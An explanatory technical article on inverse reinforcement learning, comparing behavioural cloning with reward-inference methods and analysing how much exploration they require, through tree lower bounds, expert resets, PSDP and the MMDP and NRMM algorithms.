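# How much exploration does inferring a demonstrator's goals require?

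## Inferring a goal from demonstrated behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a goal from recorded behaviour. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the human or machine that produced them is called the expert. Researchers express the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and look for one under which the expert's behaviour would be a good choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well on it, mostly by trial and error. Most IRL methods run a reinforcement learner repeatedly, which raises the question of how much trial and error the inference needs and where the learner has to do it.

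In everyday route planning, drivers trade time against distance, hills, safety and scenery. They seldom state how much each factor matters to them, but their trips reveal some of this. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, inferred a reward for road segments from 110 million recorded trips. In tests, the route with the highest inferred reward exactly matched the driver's actual route in 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for a fastest-route planner with hand-tuned penalties for U-turns, unpaved roads and similar features.

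Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of this problem for control systems in 1964, before it was called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists have used another version since the 1980s to predict how people would respond to new taxes or rules. Rawat and Rust survey the economic and machine-learning branches together in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and credit the machine-learning branch to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

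### States, policies and returns

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function, and a horizon T, which is the number of steps in one episode. In the Google Maps work, the states are road segments and the actions are turns.

A much smaller process is enough to define the other terms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid with three rows. At each step the learner moves up a row, moves down a row or stays where it is. The aim is to avoid the bottom row, and the expert does so by always staying in the centre row. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each step in the top or centre row and 0 for each step in the bottom row, and the learner sees the expert's moves but never the reward.

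A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its expected return is the total reward it collects in an episode, on average:

J(π, r) = E[r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)],

where π is the policy, r the reward, and s and a the state and action at each step. The expert's return in the grid is T, and a policy that spent every step in the top row would earn T as well. The visitation distribution records how often a policy reaches each state. The expert's puts all its weight on the centre row. The states that the expert reaches with probability above zero make up the expert support, so here the top and bottom rows lie outside it, and the demonstrations contain no information about what the expert would do there.

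### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to use demonstrations, learns a policy without a reward function. It uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each recorded state. The learner takes no steps in the environment.

The known weakness of cloning is that the training data cover the expert's states but not the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot faces a scene that no demonstration contains. One error then makes the next more likely, a problem known as compounding errors. The grid shows how large the resulting loss can be. Suppose T is 100 and the learner's policy has one flaw, which is that it moves down with probability 0.1 at the second step. At the first step, the learner copies the expert and stays in the centre.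 If it then moves down, it enters the bottom row and stays there for 99 steps, because its later actions all go straight ahead. The expected loss is 9.9 out of 100, although the error rate averaged over the episode is only one in a thousand.

Swamy and colleagues point out that a learner could do better by playing out the rest of the episode. Under a reward that favours the top two rows, it would discover that moving up first is safer, because the later slip then lands it in the centre. Its first action would differ from the expert's, but it would lose no reward.

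Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in general, an average error rate of ε per step can reduce return by up to about εT², since there are T chances to go wrong and each can spoil up to T steps. Their result became a standard argument for letting learners practise. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) weakened that argument considerably in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. If the expert is deterministic, one policy serves for all time steps, and the learner's set of candidate policies includes the expert's, then the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with T. They also proved that asking the expert for corrections during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions. For experts that randomise, the quadratic dependence on T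 can be unavoidable.

Continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, are harder. Simchowitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed smooth and stable control problems in which a learner that outputs simple policies and learns only from demonstrations makes errors that grow exponentially with T. This is compatible with the favourable analysis, which, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains, needs a more precise estimate of the expert than is achievable when actions vary continuously. Exponential growth is a worst case, however. When Foster and colleagues cloned the behaviour of a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon.

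### Proposing a reward and testing it

IRL lets the learner practise, and it needs a reward to practise on. The common form is a loop:

1. Propose a reward function under which the expert scores much better than the learner's current policy.
2. Train a new policy on that reward by reinforcement learning.
3. Run the new policy, compare its behaviour with the demonstrations, and go back to the start if some reward still tells them apart.

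Swamy and colleagues write this as a game between a policy π and a reward f drawn from a fixed class:

min over π, max over f, of J(π_E, f) − J(π, f),

where π_E is the expert's policy. If the true reward belongs to the class, a policy that drives the gap to zero for every f also earns the expert's return under the true reward, whichever one that is.

If the first policy in the grid moves at random, the reward that best separates it from the expert is 1 for staying in the centre row and −1 for everything else. Training on that reward produces a policy that stays in the centre row. This matches the expert perfectly, so the loop stops. The reward is still wrong, because it makes the top row no better than the bottom.

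The learner runs its own policy during training, so it encounters the consequences of its mistakes, which protects it against compounding errors. But the second step of the loop requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, and in the worst case the number of interactions needed grows exponentially with T.

### Why anyone wants the reward

Although copying can suffice, Ng and Russell saw two uses for the extra work of inferring a reward function: finding out what a person or animal is optimising, and training machines to perform a skill. For training, they argued that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust ...". They presented this as a presupposition of the field of reinforcement learning, and it remains the main argument for IRL over cloning.

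Route planning partly supports this. Each destination creates a slightly different decision process. With S road segments and A turns, a table of rewards needs on the order of S × A entries whatever the destination, whereas a table of policies for all destinations needs S² × A. This difference is decisive for the network that Barnes and colleagues used, which has 200 million states. They could score each segment once and then use an ordinary route finder to plan the routes. However, a reward model trained on one region was less accurate in others, which they attributed to local preferences.

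A recent experiment gives the claim less support. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave several methods 100 expert trajectories each in small random decision processes, then changed the transitions and measured the worst loss over 1,000 new versions. A reward learned in a single environment transferred slightly worse than a cloned policy, with a loss of 0.18 against 0.15 when the training environments differed from one another to a uniform degree, and 0.24 against 0.20 when they varied more unevenly. Rewards learned from demonstrations in several well-chosen environments did much better, with losses of 0.03 and 0.13 respectively. These were toy problems with 20 states, but the results expose a gap in the argument. The expert's true reward may well be the most transferable description of the task, but an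 inferred reward shares that property only to the extent that the demonstrations identify the true reward.

### Matching, identifying and transferring

Three different aims therefore go under the name of learning from an expert, and success at one does not imply success at another.

**Matching** means earning about as much as the expert, under the expert's reward, in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm with this guarantee but said that it may never recover the expert's reward.

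**Identifying** means recovering that reward, as far as behaviour allows. Many rewards usually fit the same demonstrations, and researchers call the set of all such rewards the feasible reward set. In the grid, this set includes a reward of zero everywhere. A reward can also predict behaviour well without reflecting what the demonstrator wants. In Nottingham, the Google Maps data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. That reward improves the predicted routes, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads, and it would distort the predictions if someone corrected the map without changing the reward.

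**Transferring** means obtaining a reward that produces good behaviour when conditions change. If someone blocks the centre row of the grid, the true reward sends the learner up. The reward from the loop above gives the learner no reason to prefer up to down, so it may go down and earn nothing. Rawat and Rust describe the same failure for a self-driving car whose designers infer its reward from city traffic and then send it into the countryside. However, transfer can require less than full identification. To cope with the blocked row, the learner must know that the top is better than the bottom, but not by how much.

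### What the learner spends, and on what

Efficiency in reported results can refer to demonstrations, interactions or computation. Demonstrations take the expert's time, and on a robot each one may need a skilled operator. Interactions are steps that the learner takes in the environment or in a simulator of it. Computation is the work of fitting rewards and policies. A method can use little of one and a lot of another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly error falls as the number of demonstrations grows. Swamy and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations at 25 and plot performance against the number of interactions. Barnes and colleagues had plenty of trips and a complete map, but their final model took 1.4 years of processor time, spread over a large cluster.

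"Exploration" is just as ambiguous. Most often it means searching for a good policy under a proposed reward, as when a learner tries one corridor of a maze after another. It can also mean learning the transitions, that is, what each action does. A robot in an unfamiliar room does both at once, and both require interacting with the room. A route planner already knows where each turn leads, so its search requires only computation.

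Exploration can also mean that the learner seeks out expert behaviour in new states or environments, which uses up demonstrations. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose which of 100 mazes the expert would tackle next. With 20 demonstrations it reached the accuracy that took 100 when it worked through the mazes in turn. Many of the mazes it chose had no reachable goal, and the expert's aimless wandering there showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another.

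How much exploration is needed to infer goals depends on the aim and on which resource is being counted. Cloning can match an expert in a familiar environment without any interaction, provided that there are enough demonstrations and errors do not compound badly. A standard IRL method with the same aim may need an enormous amount of interaction. For transfer, more practice in the original environment may not help, because some features of the reward do not show in the expert's behaviour there. Villin and colleagues note that no number of further demonstrations under the same transitions will reveal these features.

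## Why standard reward inference can require searching everywhere

The two players in the IRL game are parts of one algorithm. The policy player chooses a policy π from a set Π to minimize J(π_E, f) − J(π, f), the difference between the expert's and the learner's expected return. The reward player chooses a reward function f from a set F to maximize it.

The reward player looks for a reward that makes the lead large, and the policy player tries to make it small. If Π contains the expert's policy, the policy player can always keep the lead at zero by choosing that policy.

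The algorithm searches in rounds for a policy that keeps the lead small under every reward in F. If each player made the best reply to the other's last choice, the two could cycle, like rock-paper-scissors players who always pick whatever would have won the previous throw. The standard remedy is for one player to keep making best replies while the other adjusts gradually. The gradual player uses a no-regret method, whose average score over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) sorts IRL algorithms by which player adjusts gradually.

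### Dual and primal algorithms

Each round of a dual algorithm uses reinforcement learning or a planner to find the best policy for the current reward, then adjusts the reward slightly.

Maximum-entropy IRL works this way. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used it to model the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The reward is a weighted sum of road features, such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Given the weights, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so equally good routes are equally likely and better ones are exponentially more likely. Each round computes how often the model would use each kind of road and compares this with what the drivers did. If the model makes more left turns than the drivers, the weight on left turns goes down. Without randomness in the policy, a small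 change in the reward could switch the best response to a completely different policy, and the rounds might never settle.

In a primal algorithm, the policy changes slowly and the reward is a best response. In each round, the algorithm picks the reward that best separates the current policy from the expert. The textbook version then trains the policy on the average of all the rewards so far, which changes less and less over time.

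Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Swamy and colleagues class as primal, updates the policy in smaller steps. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a classifier to distinguish the learner's states and actions from the expert's. The policy earns more reward for behaviour that the classifier rates as more likely to be the expert's. After each classifier update, the policy makes one limited improvement, then the classifier trains again on fresh episodes. Ho and Ermon wanted to avoid solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, but their method still needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts by reinforcement learning on the true reward.

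The main difficulty is the work required in each round, not the number of rounds. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues proved that, for both primal and dual algorithms, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with T. Their proof assumes a routine that supplies the best response on demand, and it doesn't count the resources that routine uses. Villin and colleagues note that repeated reinforcement learning accounts for most of the resources used by any IRL method.

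### A tree with one rewarding leaf

In their 2023 paper, Swamy and colleagues used a tree environment to show how much exploration standard reward inference can require. The learner starts at the root and chooses among |A| actions at each step. Each sequence of T actions leads to a different end point, or leaf, so there are |A|^T leaves. The expert always turns left and ends at the leftmost leaf. The set F contains one reward for each leaf, equal to 1 at that leaf and 0 elsewhere, and Π contains every path from the root to a leaf. The true reward is the one for the expert's leaf.

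Suppose the learner's first policy ends at some other leaf. The reward that best separates it from the expert puts 1 on the leftmost leaf, which is the true reward. The algorithm has therefore inferred the reward correctly in its first round and only has to train a policy on it. But the reinforcement learning routine starts at the root with no information about where any path leads, and every path except the expert's earns 0, even one that turns left 19 times out of 20. Each failure rules out only one leaf, so the routine can do no better than try the leaves one after another.

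With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves. A search in random order visits about half of them on average, which takes over 10 million interactions at 20 steps per episode. A simulator that runs 1,000 episodes a second could cover the whole tree in 17 minutes. For a 40-step task, the same simulator would need about 35 years.

The theorem covers both the dual and the primal template. For each, there is an environment, an expert, a policy set and a reward set for which finding a policy whose return falls short of the expert's by at most half the maximum value takes a number of interactions at least proportional to |A|^T. Even with this tolerance, only the expert's own path is good enough in the tree, because every path earns either 1 or 0.

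A dual algorithm may also have to search more than once. In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) describe a version of the tree where the proposed reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and 1 at some unrelated leaf. A learner that finds the unrelated leaf first does as well as the expert under that reward. The next reward moves the extra 1 to another leaf, and the learner has to search again. A learner that kept a full map of the tree could avoid the later searches, but making the map would already have required exponential exploration.

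Smaller policy steps, like those of GAIL, do not remove the problem. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that even if the reward player could choose only the true reward, a primal method would eventually have to find the best policy for it, which takes extensive exploration in the worst case.

The construction comes from the theory of ordinary reinforcement learning. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, gives a binary tree with a single rewarding leaf and credits the result to Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, who published it in 1999. In this older version, the rewarding leaf is chosen at random, so that an algorithm can't succeed just because a habit, such as always trying left first, happens to suit how the actions are labelled. The learner also has a generative model, which is a simulator that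 returns the outcome of any action in any state on request. It can jump straight to the bottom of the tree without walking down from the root, but it still needs a number of requests exponential in T because it has no idea which leaf to look at.

### What the bound does and does not cover

The demonstrations give an IRL learner some idea which leaf to look at. A single demonstration contains the 20 states on the path and the action the expert took in each. Behavioural cloning copies those actions and reaches the right leaf without any interaction. The lower bound therefore applies to two algorithm templates, not to imitation in general. *Of Moments and Matching* makes a similar comparison with an earlier tree. A learner that matches the expert's rewards must choose among |A|^T paths, whereas one that matches the expert's actions chooses among |A| options at each of T states. With two actions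 and 20 steps, the first has 1,048,576 possibilities and the second has 40.

The exponential cost arises because the standard templates turn imitation into repeated reinforcement learning. The demonstrations influence which reward the algorithm proposes, but the routine that then trains the policy does not use them. It searches all possible policies for the best one, and extra demonstrations would not narrow the search. Swamy and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, because it solves a relatively easy problem by repeatedly solving a hard one.

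Some methods dispense with the loop. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) uses a property of experts that follow the maximum-entropy model with continuous actions. Write Q(s, a) for the return that the expert can expect after taking action a in state s, including a bonus for later randomness. If a small change to an action makes the expert more likely to choose it, the same change also raises Q:

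∇ₐ log π_E(a | s) = ∇ₐ Q(s, a).

A good enough model of how the expert's actions vary already contains information about what the expert values. The method trains each of its components once instead of alternating between reward and policy. Swamy and colleagues had objected to earlier methods that obtain rewards from Q-values, because these values mix the expert's goal with the environment's transitions. The learner therefore has to use data to learn the transitions and then filter them out to get the reward.

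The tree also combines three features that many real tasks lack.

1. **The learner does not know the transitions.** Given a map of the tree, a planner could start at the rewarded leaf and trace its path back to the root in 20 steps. Ziebart and colleagues had a map of Pittsburgh with over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. The number of routes grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all was out of the question. Their algorithm instead worked backwards from the destination, segment by segment, in polynomial time and without any trial drives. A leading example of a dual method thus avoided the interaction cost in its original application.
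2. **Different paths never meet.** The tree has at least as many states as paths. In the three-row grid, 100 steps allow an astronomical number of paths, but they all pass through the same 300 combinations of row and step. Kakade notes that the cost of many reinforcement learning algorithms is polynomial in the number of states, which makes the grid easy. This is little comfort for a robot with a camera, since it may never see exactly the same image twice.
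3. **The reward gives no hints.** A simulated robot that walks a short way before falling usually earns more than one that falls at once, and it can improve from there. Ho and Ermon's method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on simulated robot tasks, with far less practice than an exhaustive search would take.

Ren and colleagues still argue that the tree is more than a pathological case. They ran a primal method for 100,000 interactions and tracked how far the expert outscored the learner under the current reward. Even as the policy improved, the reward kept changing in ways that widened the gap again. This is good evidence that the learner spends practice adapting to a changing reward, but it does not show that the amount of practice grows exponentially with the length of the task.

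### Why the learner should still practise

Cloning solves the tree without interacting with the environment, but interaction can still help an imitator by showing it the consequences of its own mistakes. With the flawed policy from the three-row grid, a cloning algorithm can measure only the policy's tiny error rate in the expert's states. An IRL algorithm runs the policy, records its long stay in the bottom row, and can choose a reward that penalises every step spent there.

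Swamy and colleagues turned this into a general guarantee in 2021. If the learner's and the expert's average reward per step differ by at most ε under every reward function in F, then the learner's loss is at most proportional to εT. That is a factor of T better than the general worst case for cloning. The guarantee applies to learners that solve the game, and it does not cover how much work solving it takes.

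In Ho and Ermon's experiments with a simulated humanoid, their method matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On a simpler task, moving a simulated arm to a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. They say their learner explores randomly to discover which actions bring its behaviour closer to the expert's. It could learn this faster by asking the expert, as some other methods do, but that takes up the expert's time. They also suggest starting the learner from a cloned policy rather than from scratch.

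The learner has to run its own policy to learn from its mistakes, but Wu and colleagues argue that it need only compete with policies that visit roughly the same states as the expert. This set is often much smaller than the set of all policies the environment allows. In the tree, it could be as small as a single path. The remedy Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2023 narrows the search by starting practice episodes in states from the demonstrations, but in the worst case its errors again grow with T².

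## Competing with the expert instead of the best possible policy

A learner can match the expert without finding the best policy for any proposed reward. It only has to do as well as the expert, on average over the rounds, under the rewards that the reward player proposes. The reward player looks for rewards under which the expert does better than the learner, so if the expert's average lead is close to zero, the expert can't do much better under any reward in F, including the true one.

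Matching the expert can be much easier than finding the best possible policy. Suppose that in the three-row grid, with 100 steps, the reward player proposes 1 for each step in the top row, 0.5 for the centre and 0 for the bottom. The expert stays in the centre and earns 50, while the best policy moves up at once and earns 99.5. A standard algorithm keeps training until the learner finds the top row, even though the expert never goes there and the next proposal may give it no reward. If the target is to match the expert, a learner that stays in the centre row needs no more training for this proposal, because it also earns 50.

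Swamy and colleagues call this an expert-competitive response, as opposed to a best response.

### Why the weaker target is enough

Suppose the game lasts N rounds, with reward fᵢ and policy πᵢ in round i. Ren and colleagues place one condition on the policy player, which must hold whatever rewards come up:

Σᵢ [J(π_E, fᵢ) − J(πᵢ, fᵢ)] ≤ Reg_π(N).

The left side is the expert's total lead over all rounds. The algorithm guarantees in advance that this total will be at most Reg_π(N), called its expert-relative regret. The condition does not involve the best policy for fᵢ, and a round in which the learner beats the expert can make up for one in which it falls short.

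The reward player must be no-regret, meaning that its total score comes within T × Reg_f(N) of what the best single reward in F would have scored against the same policies, and that Reg_f(N)/N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows. Ordinary gradient steps achieve this because the expert's lead is a linear function of the reward.

The learner's final policy, π̄, picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends. The true reward is r. The proof that π̄ competes with the expert is four lines long.

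1. J(π_E, r) − J(π̄, r) = (1/N) Σᵢ [J(π_E, r) − J(πᵢ, r)]. The return of a random mixture is the average of the returns of its parts.
2. This is at most max over f in F of (1/N) Σᵢ [J(π_E, f) − J(πᵢ, f)]. The true reward is one of the candidates, so the maximum can't be smaller than its value at r.
3. That is at most (1/N) Σᵢ [J(π_E, fᵢ) − J(πᵢ, fᵢ)] + T × Reg_f(N)/N. Line 2 gives the score of the best single reward in hindsight, and a no-regret player's actual proposals score almost as much.
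4. That is at most Reg_π(N)/N + T × Reg_f(N)/N, by the condition on the policy player.

With enough rounds, the second term becomes negligible, leaving only the learner's average shortfall against the expert under the proposed rewards. If that shortfall is 2 points per round, the learner's final policy earns at most about 2 points less than the expert under the true reward. This holds even if none of the proposed rewards is the true one, and the learner doesn't need to identify which is closest.

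Line 2 holds only if the true reward belongs to F. Suppose F contains only rewards based on distance and travel time, while the expert also cares about scenery. A learner could then match the expert under every reward in F and still choose routes that the expert would dislike.

Ren and colleagues also assume that the expert's policy belongs to Π. None of the four lines uses this assumption, but it affects whether any algorithm can meet the condition. If no available policy can match the expert, the expert might keep the same lead in every round, and Reg_π(N) would then grow in proportion to N. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that can complete a backflip from the halfway point but may be unable to reach that point.

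The condition builds on an earlier, more general theorem about two-player zero-sum games, which Swamy and colleagues proved in 2023 under the usual convexity assumptions. Suppose one player uses a no-regret method and the other answers each move with a "relative best response", meaning one that does at most ε worse than some fixed strategy would against that move. Then, averaged over the rounds, those answers do nearly as well as the fixed strategy against every move the opponent could make, with a gap of at most ε plus a term that shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Swamy and colleagues apply the theorem to IRL by taking the expert's policy as the fixed strategy. Their theorem requires the ε bound on the answers to hold in every round. Ren and colleagues require it only on average, because some algorithms that learn a model of the environment guarantee no more than that.

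Swamy and colleagues asked whether dual algorithms could also save effort by searching only near the expert's states. In a footnote, they say they got this wrong in an earlier draft, where they answered no. A textbook dual algorithm computes the best response to each proposed reward. That policy may behave nothing like the expert, so a search near the expert's states may not find it. The theorem solves this problem by showing that the algorithm does not need the best response. Primal algorithms do not have the problem, because the expert's policy is itself an equilibrium strategy for the policy player.

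### Practising from the expert's states

To meet the condition, an algorithm has to use the demonstrations when it trains the policy. Swamy and colleagues do this with expert resets, starting practice episodes in states from the demonstrations instead of at the usual starting point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe the change as replacing a global search with a local one. The learner then competes with policies that spend their time in states similar to the reset states.

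The method comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues (2003), in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, assumed that someone gives the learner a base distribution μₜ for each time step, which says roughly how often a good policy visits each state at that step. Their algorithm, PSDP, then builds a separate policy for each step, working backwards:

1. Sample states from the base distribution for the last step, T. Choose the policy π_T in Π that earns the most reward from a single action there.
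2. Sample states for step T − 1. Choose the policy that earns the most over the remaining two steps, given that π_T will take the last action.
3. Continue back to the first step, always holding the later policies fixed.

Each stage involves only one decision. With two actions, the algorithm can start from each sampled state, try both, and label the state with whichever action did better. It gives the label more weight if the difference was large. Choosing the policy is then a standard classification problem.

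The binary tree shows how much this helps. In the 20-step version, suppose the proposed reward is 1 at the expert's leaf and 0 elsewhere. The learner starts at the expert's last decision, where one action earns 1 and the other earns 0, so it needs two trials of one step each. It then repeats this from one level higher each time, trying both actions and already knowing how to finish. The whole search takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 interactions, compared with an average of over 10 million for trying the leaves in random order.

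The general guarantee follows from changing the expert into the learner one step at a time. A combined policy follows the expert for the first t steps and the learned policies after that, so it is the expert's policy when t = T and the learner's when t = 0. Reducing t by one changes a single action, in a state that the expert reached, and leaves the policies for later steps the same. PSDP optimised this choice of action using the expert's states. If the expert's policy is in Π and the optimisation at each step comes within εT of the best available return, each change lowers the return by at most εT. After all T changes, the learner's return is at most εT² below the expert's.

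If the base distribution does not match the expert's, Bagnell and colleagues' theorem adds a penalty of up to dT² on the same scale, where d is the difference in probability between the two distributions, summed over states and averaged over steps. IRL can keep this penalty small because the demonstrations are samples from the expert's distribution. Swamy and colleagues assumed unlimited demonstrations, which makes the penalty zero, but a finite set leaves some sampling error.

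Bagnell and colleagues had to get their base distributions elsewhere. For small mazes, they started with a uniform distribution over the cells. In one maze, the resulting policy took a total of 55 steps to reach the goal from all the starting cells, compared with a best possible total of 39 for a robot with unlimited memory. When they ran PSDP again with a base distribution computed from the first policy, the total fell to 48. For a simulated two-legged robot, they took the distribution from the trajectories of a simpler controller. PSDP's policy kept the robot walking at 31% less cost per step than that controller. The learner therefore does at least as well as the reference policy, and can do better if improvements are available in the states where it practises.

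*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) later applied a similar idea in robotics, while the robot is acting. A cloned policy proposes an eight-step plan, and the robot searches only for corrections to it. The search runs inside a learned model of the environment, and a learned reward scores how expert-like each outcome is.

### Why covering the expert's states is not enough

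Results on ordinary reinforcement learning show that a reset distribution can include the states that matter and still be inadequate. They also help to explain why the expert is a convenient target.

The classic guarantee that PSDP finds the best policy overall, rather than one that competes with a known reference, needs an assumption called policy completeness. It requires that, whichever policy in Π acts from the next step onwards, Π also contains a policy that takes the best action now in every state. This is much stronger than assuming that Π contains the optimal policy.

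*The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) shows what can go wrong without it in a two-step problem. The reset distribution covers everything the learner needs, but it also includes a state that no policy can reach from the start. At the second step, the two available policies earn 0.5 and 0.5 + γ on average over the reset states, where γ is tiny, so a finite sample can easily favour the worse one. If the learner picks that policy, the wrong policy for the first step also looks better, with a value of 0.75 against 0.25 for the right one. The combined policy falls short of the best by 1 + γ, however small γ is.

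Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, obtained a general lower bound, with the help of GPT 5.6 Pro, which shows that the difficulty is not specific to PSDP. A learner can need a number of episodes exponential in T even when the optimal policy is in Π and the reset distribution gives every state at least a quarter of the probability with which any policy could reach it.

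Li's example works like a combination lock with a hidden sequence of correct actions. Observations practically never repeat, so the learner can't tell where it is. The resets place the learner in a mixture of good states, bad states and decoys. It then sees the same mixture of rewards whatever it tries, unless it guesses the entire remaining sequence.

Resetting to states the optimal policy visits would make this lock quick to solve. Halfway through the episode, the correct action from such a state leads to a reward of 0.5 and the wrong one leads to 0. A backward search could learn the correct action in two tries, then move one step earlier and repeat.

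The difference arises because PSDP averages performance over the reset states. If the expert never visits many of those states, a policy can gain there, lose in the states the expert does visit, and still have a good average. When all the reset states come from the expert, gains elsewhere can't offset the loss. Demonstrations therefore provide useful starting states, the right proportions in which to sample them, and a policy to compete with, the expert's, which visits states in those proportions.

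A learner also can't always produce a good reset distribution for itself. Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied problems in which one exists but the learner isn't given it. Even with policy completeness and a simulator that answers any request, as in Kakade's tree, the learner needed a number of requests exponential in T. In such problems, knowing where a good policy spends its time saves an exponential amount of interaction.

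### Two algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning

PSDP needs a reward function to optimise, and in IRL the reward player supplies it. Swamy and colleagues developed two algorithms from this combination.

**Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP)** learns a separate policy for each step, working backwards as in PSDP. To train the policy for step t, the learner starts in one of the expert's states for that step, takes a random action, and then follows the policies it has already learned for later steps until the episode ends. After many such episodes, the algorithm solves a small game between two players. The reward player searches for a reward under which the expert's action at step t leads to a better outcome than the learner's, if the learner's later policies are followed after either action. The policy player searches for a policy for step t for which no such reward exists.

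Unlike cloning, MMDP accounts for the consequences of each action given the learner's actual abilities, so it can find the protective first move up in the grid. The main version of MMDP uses a new reward at each step, so it ends with T policies and up to T different rewards. None of those rewards is meant to estimate the expert's goal.

**No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM)** learns a single policy for all steps, which is more practical when episodes are long. Swamy and colleagues did not implement MMDP for their own experiments because the tasks could last 1,000 steps. In each round, NRMM does the following:

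1. Pick a time step at random and start the learner in one of the expert's states for that step.
2. Take a random action, then follow the current policy to the end of the episode. Repeat this many times.
3. Choose the reward that best separates the current policy from the expert over whole episodes.
4. Use that reward to score the actions tried in step 2, and update the policy on the data from all rounds so far.

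The third step compares whole episodes because comparing partial ones is noisier. If the rewards at different steps vary independently, each with variance σ², the comparison has a variance of 2Tσ² for whole episodes of T steps and T(T − 1)σ² for partial ones. With 1,000 steps, the second variance is about 500 times the first.

Both algorithms also have dual versions, which run a complete local search for each proposed reward. Dual MMDP, for example, goes through all T steps in every round, so its total number of steps is T times the number of rounds. The relative best response theorem justifies these versions.

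### How much interaction the guarantee allows

Swamy and colleagues proved the same bound for one iteration of MMDP and one iteration of NRMM. To bring the error of that iteration down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs a number of interactions on the order of

log(|Π||F|/δ) × T³|A|²/ε².

The algorithm has to estimate the payoff of all |Π||F| pairs of a policy and a reward to within ε. One episode with a random action provides evidence about every policy that would have taken that action, so the algorithm doesn't need separate episodes for each pair, and only the logarithm of the number of pairs appears in the bound. Random actions contribute a factor of |A|², since each action comes up only once in |A| tries on average. The return of an episode can vary by an amount proportional to T, which contributes T², and each episode can last T steps, which contributes the remaining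 T.

We can compare this guarantee with exhaustive search on the binary tree, setting all unstated constants to one and ignoring δ. The tree has 2^T policies and 2^T rewards, so the logarithm is 2T × ln 2, or about 1.39T. With two actions, |A|² is 4.

The remaining quantity is ε. The lower bound for standard IRL concerns finding a policy that falls short of the expert by less than 0.5. MMDP guarantees a shortfall of at most εT², where ε is the average error over the steps, so ε has to be about 0.5/T². This makes 1/ε² equal to 4T⁴. One iteration therefore needs

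1.39T × 4T³ × 4T⁴ ≈ 22T⁸

interactions. MMDP has T iterations, which brings the total to about 22T⁹.

| Steps (T) | MMDP guarantee, 22T⁹ | Leaves in the tree, 2^T | Backward search, each action tried once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 420 |
| 40 | 5.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,640 |
| 57 | 1.41 × 10¹⁷ | 1.44 × 10¹⁷ | 3,306 |
| 100 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10,100 |

The guarantee is smaller than the number of leaves only at 57 steps or more. At 20 steps it is about 10 million times larger, so by this measure the "efficient" algorithm looks far worse than trying every leaf. By 57 steps, both numbers are far larger than any learner could reach.

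The last column shows why the guarantee should not be read as a forecast. It counts the interactions in the backward search described earlier, with a reward of 1 at the expert's leaf. That search needs few interactions because the tree has no randomness, so one trial settles each choice. The 22T⁹ bound must hold for every problem with the same numbers of policies, rewards and actions, including very noisy ones. The number of leaves, by contrast, is close to the number of interactions a standard algorithm needs in this tree.

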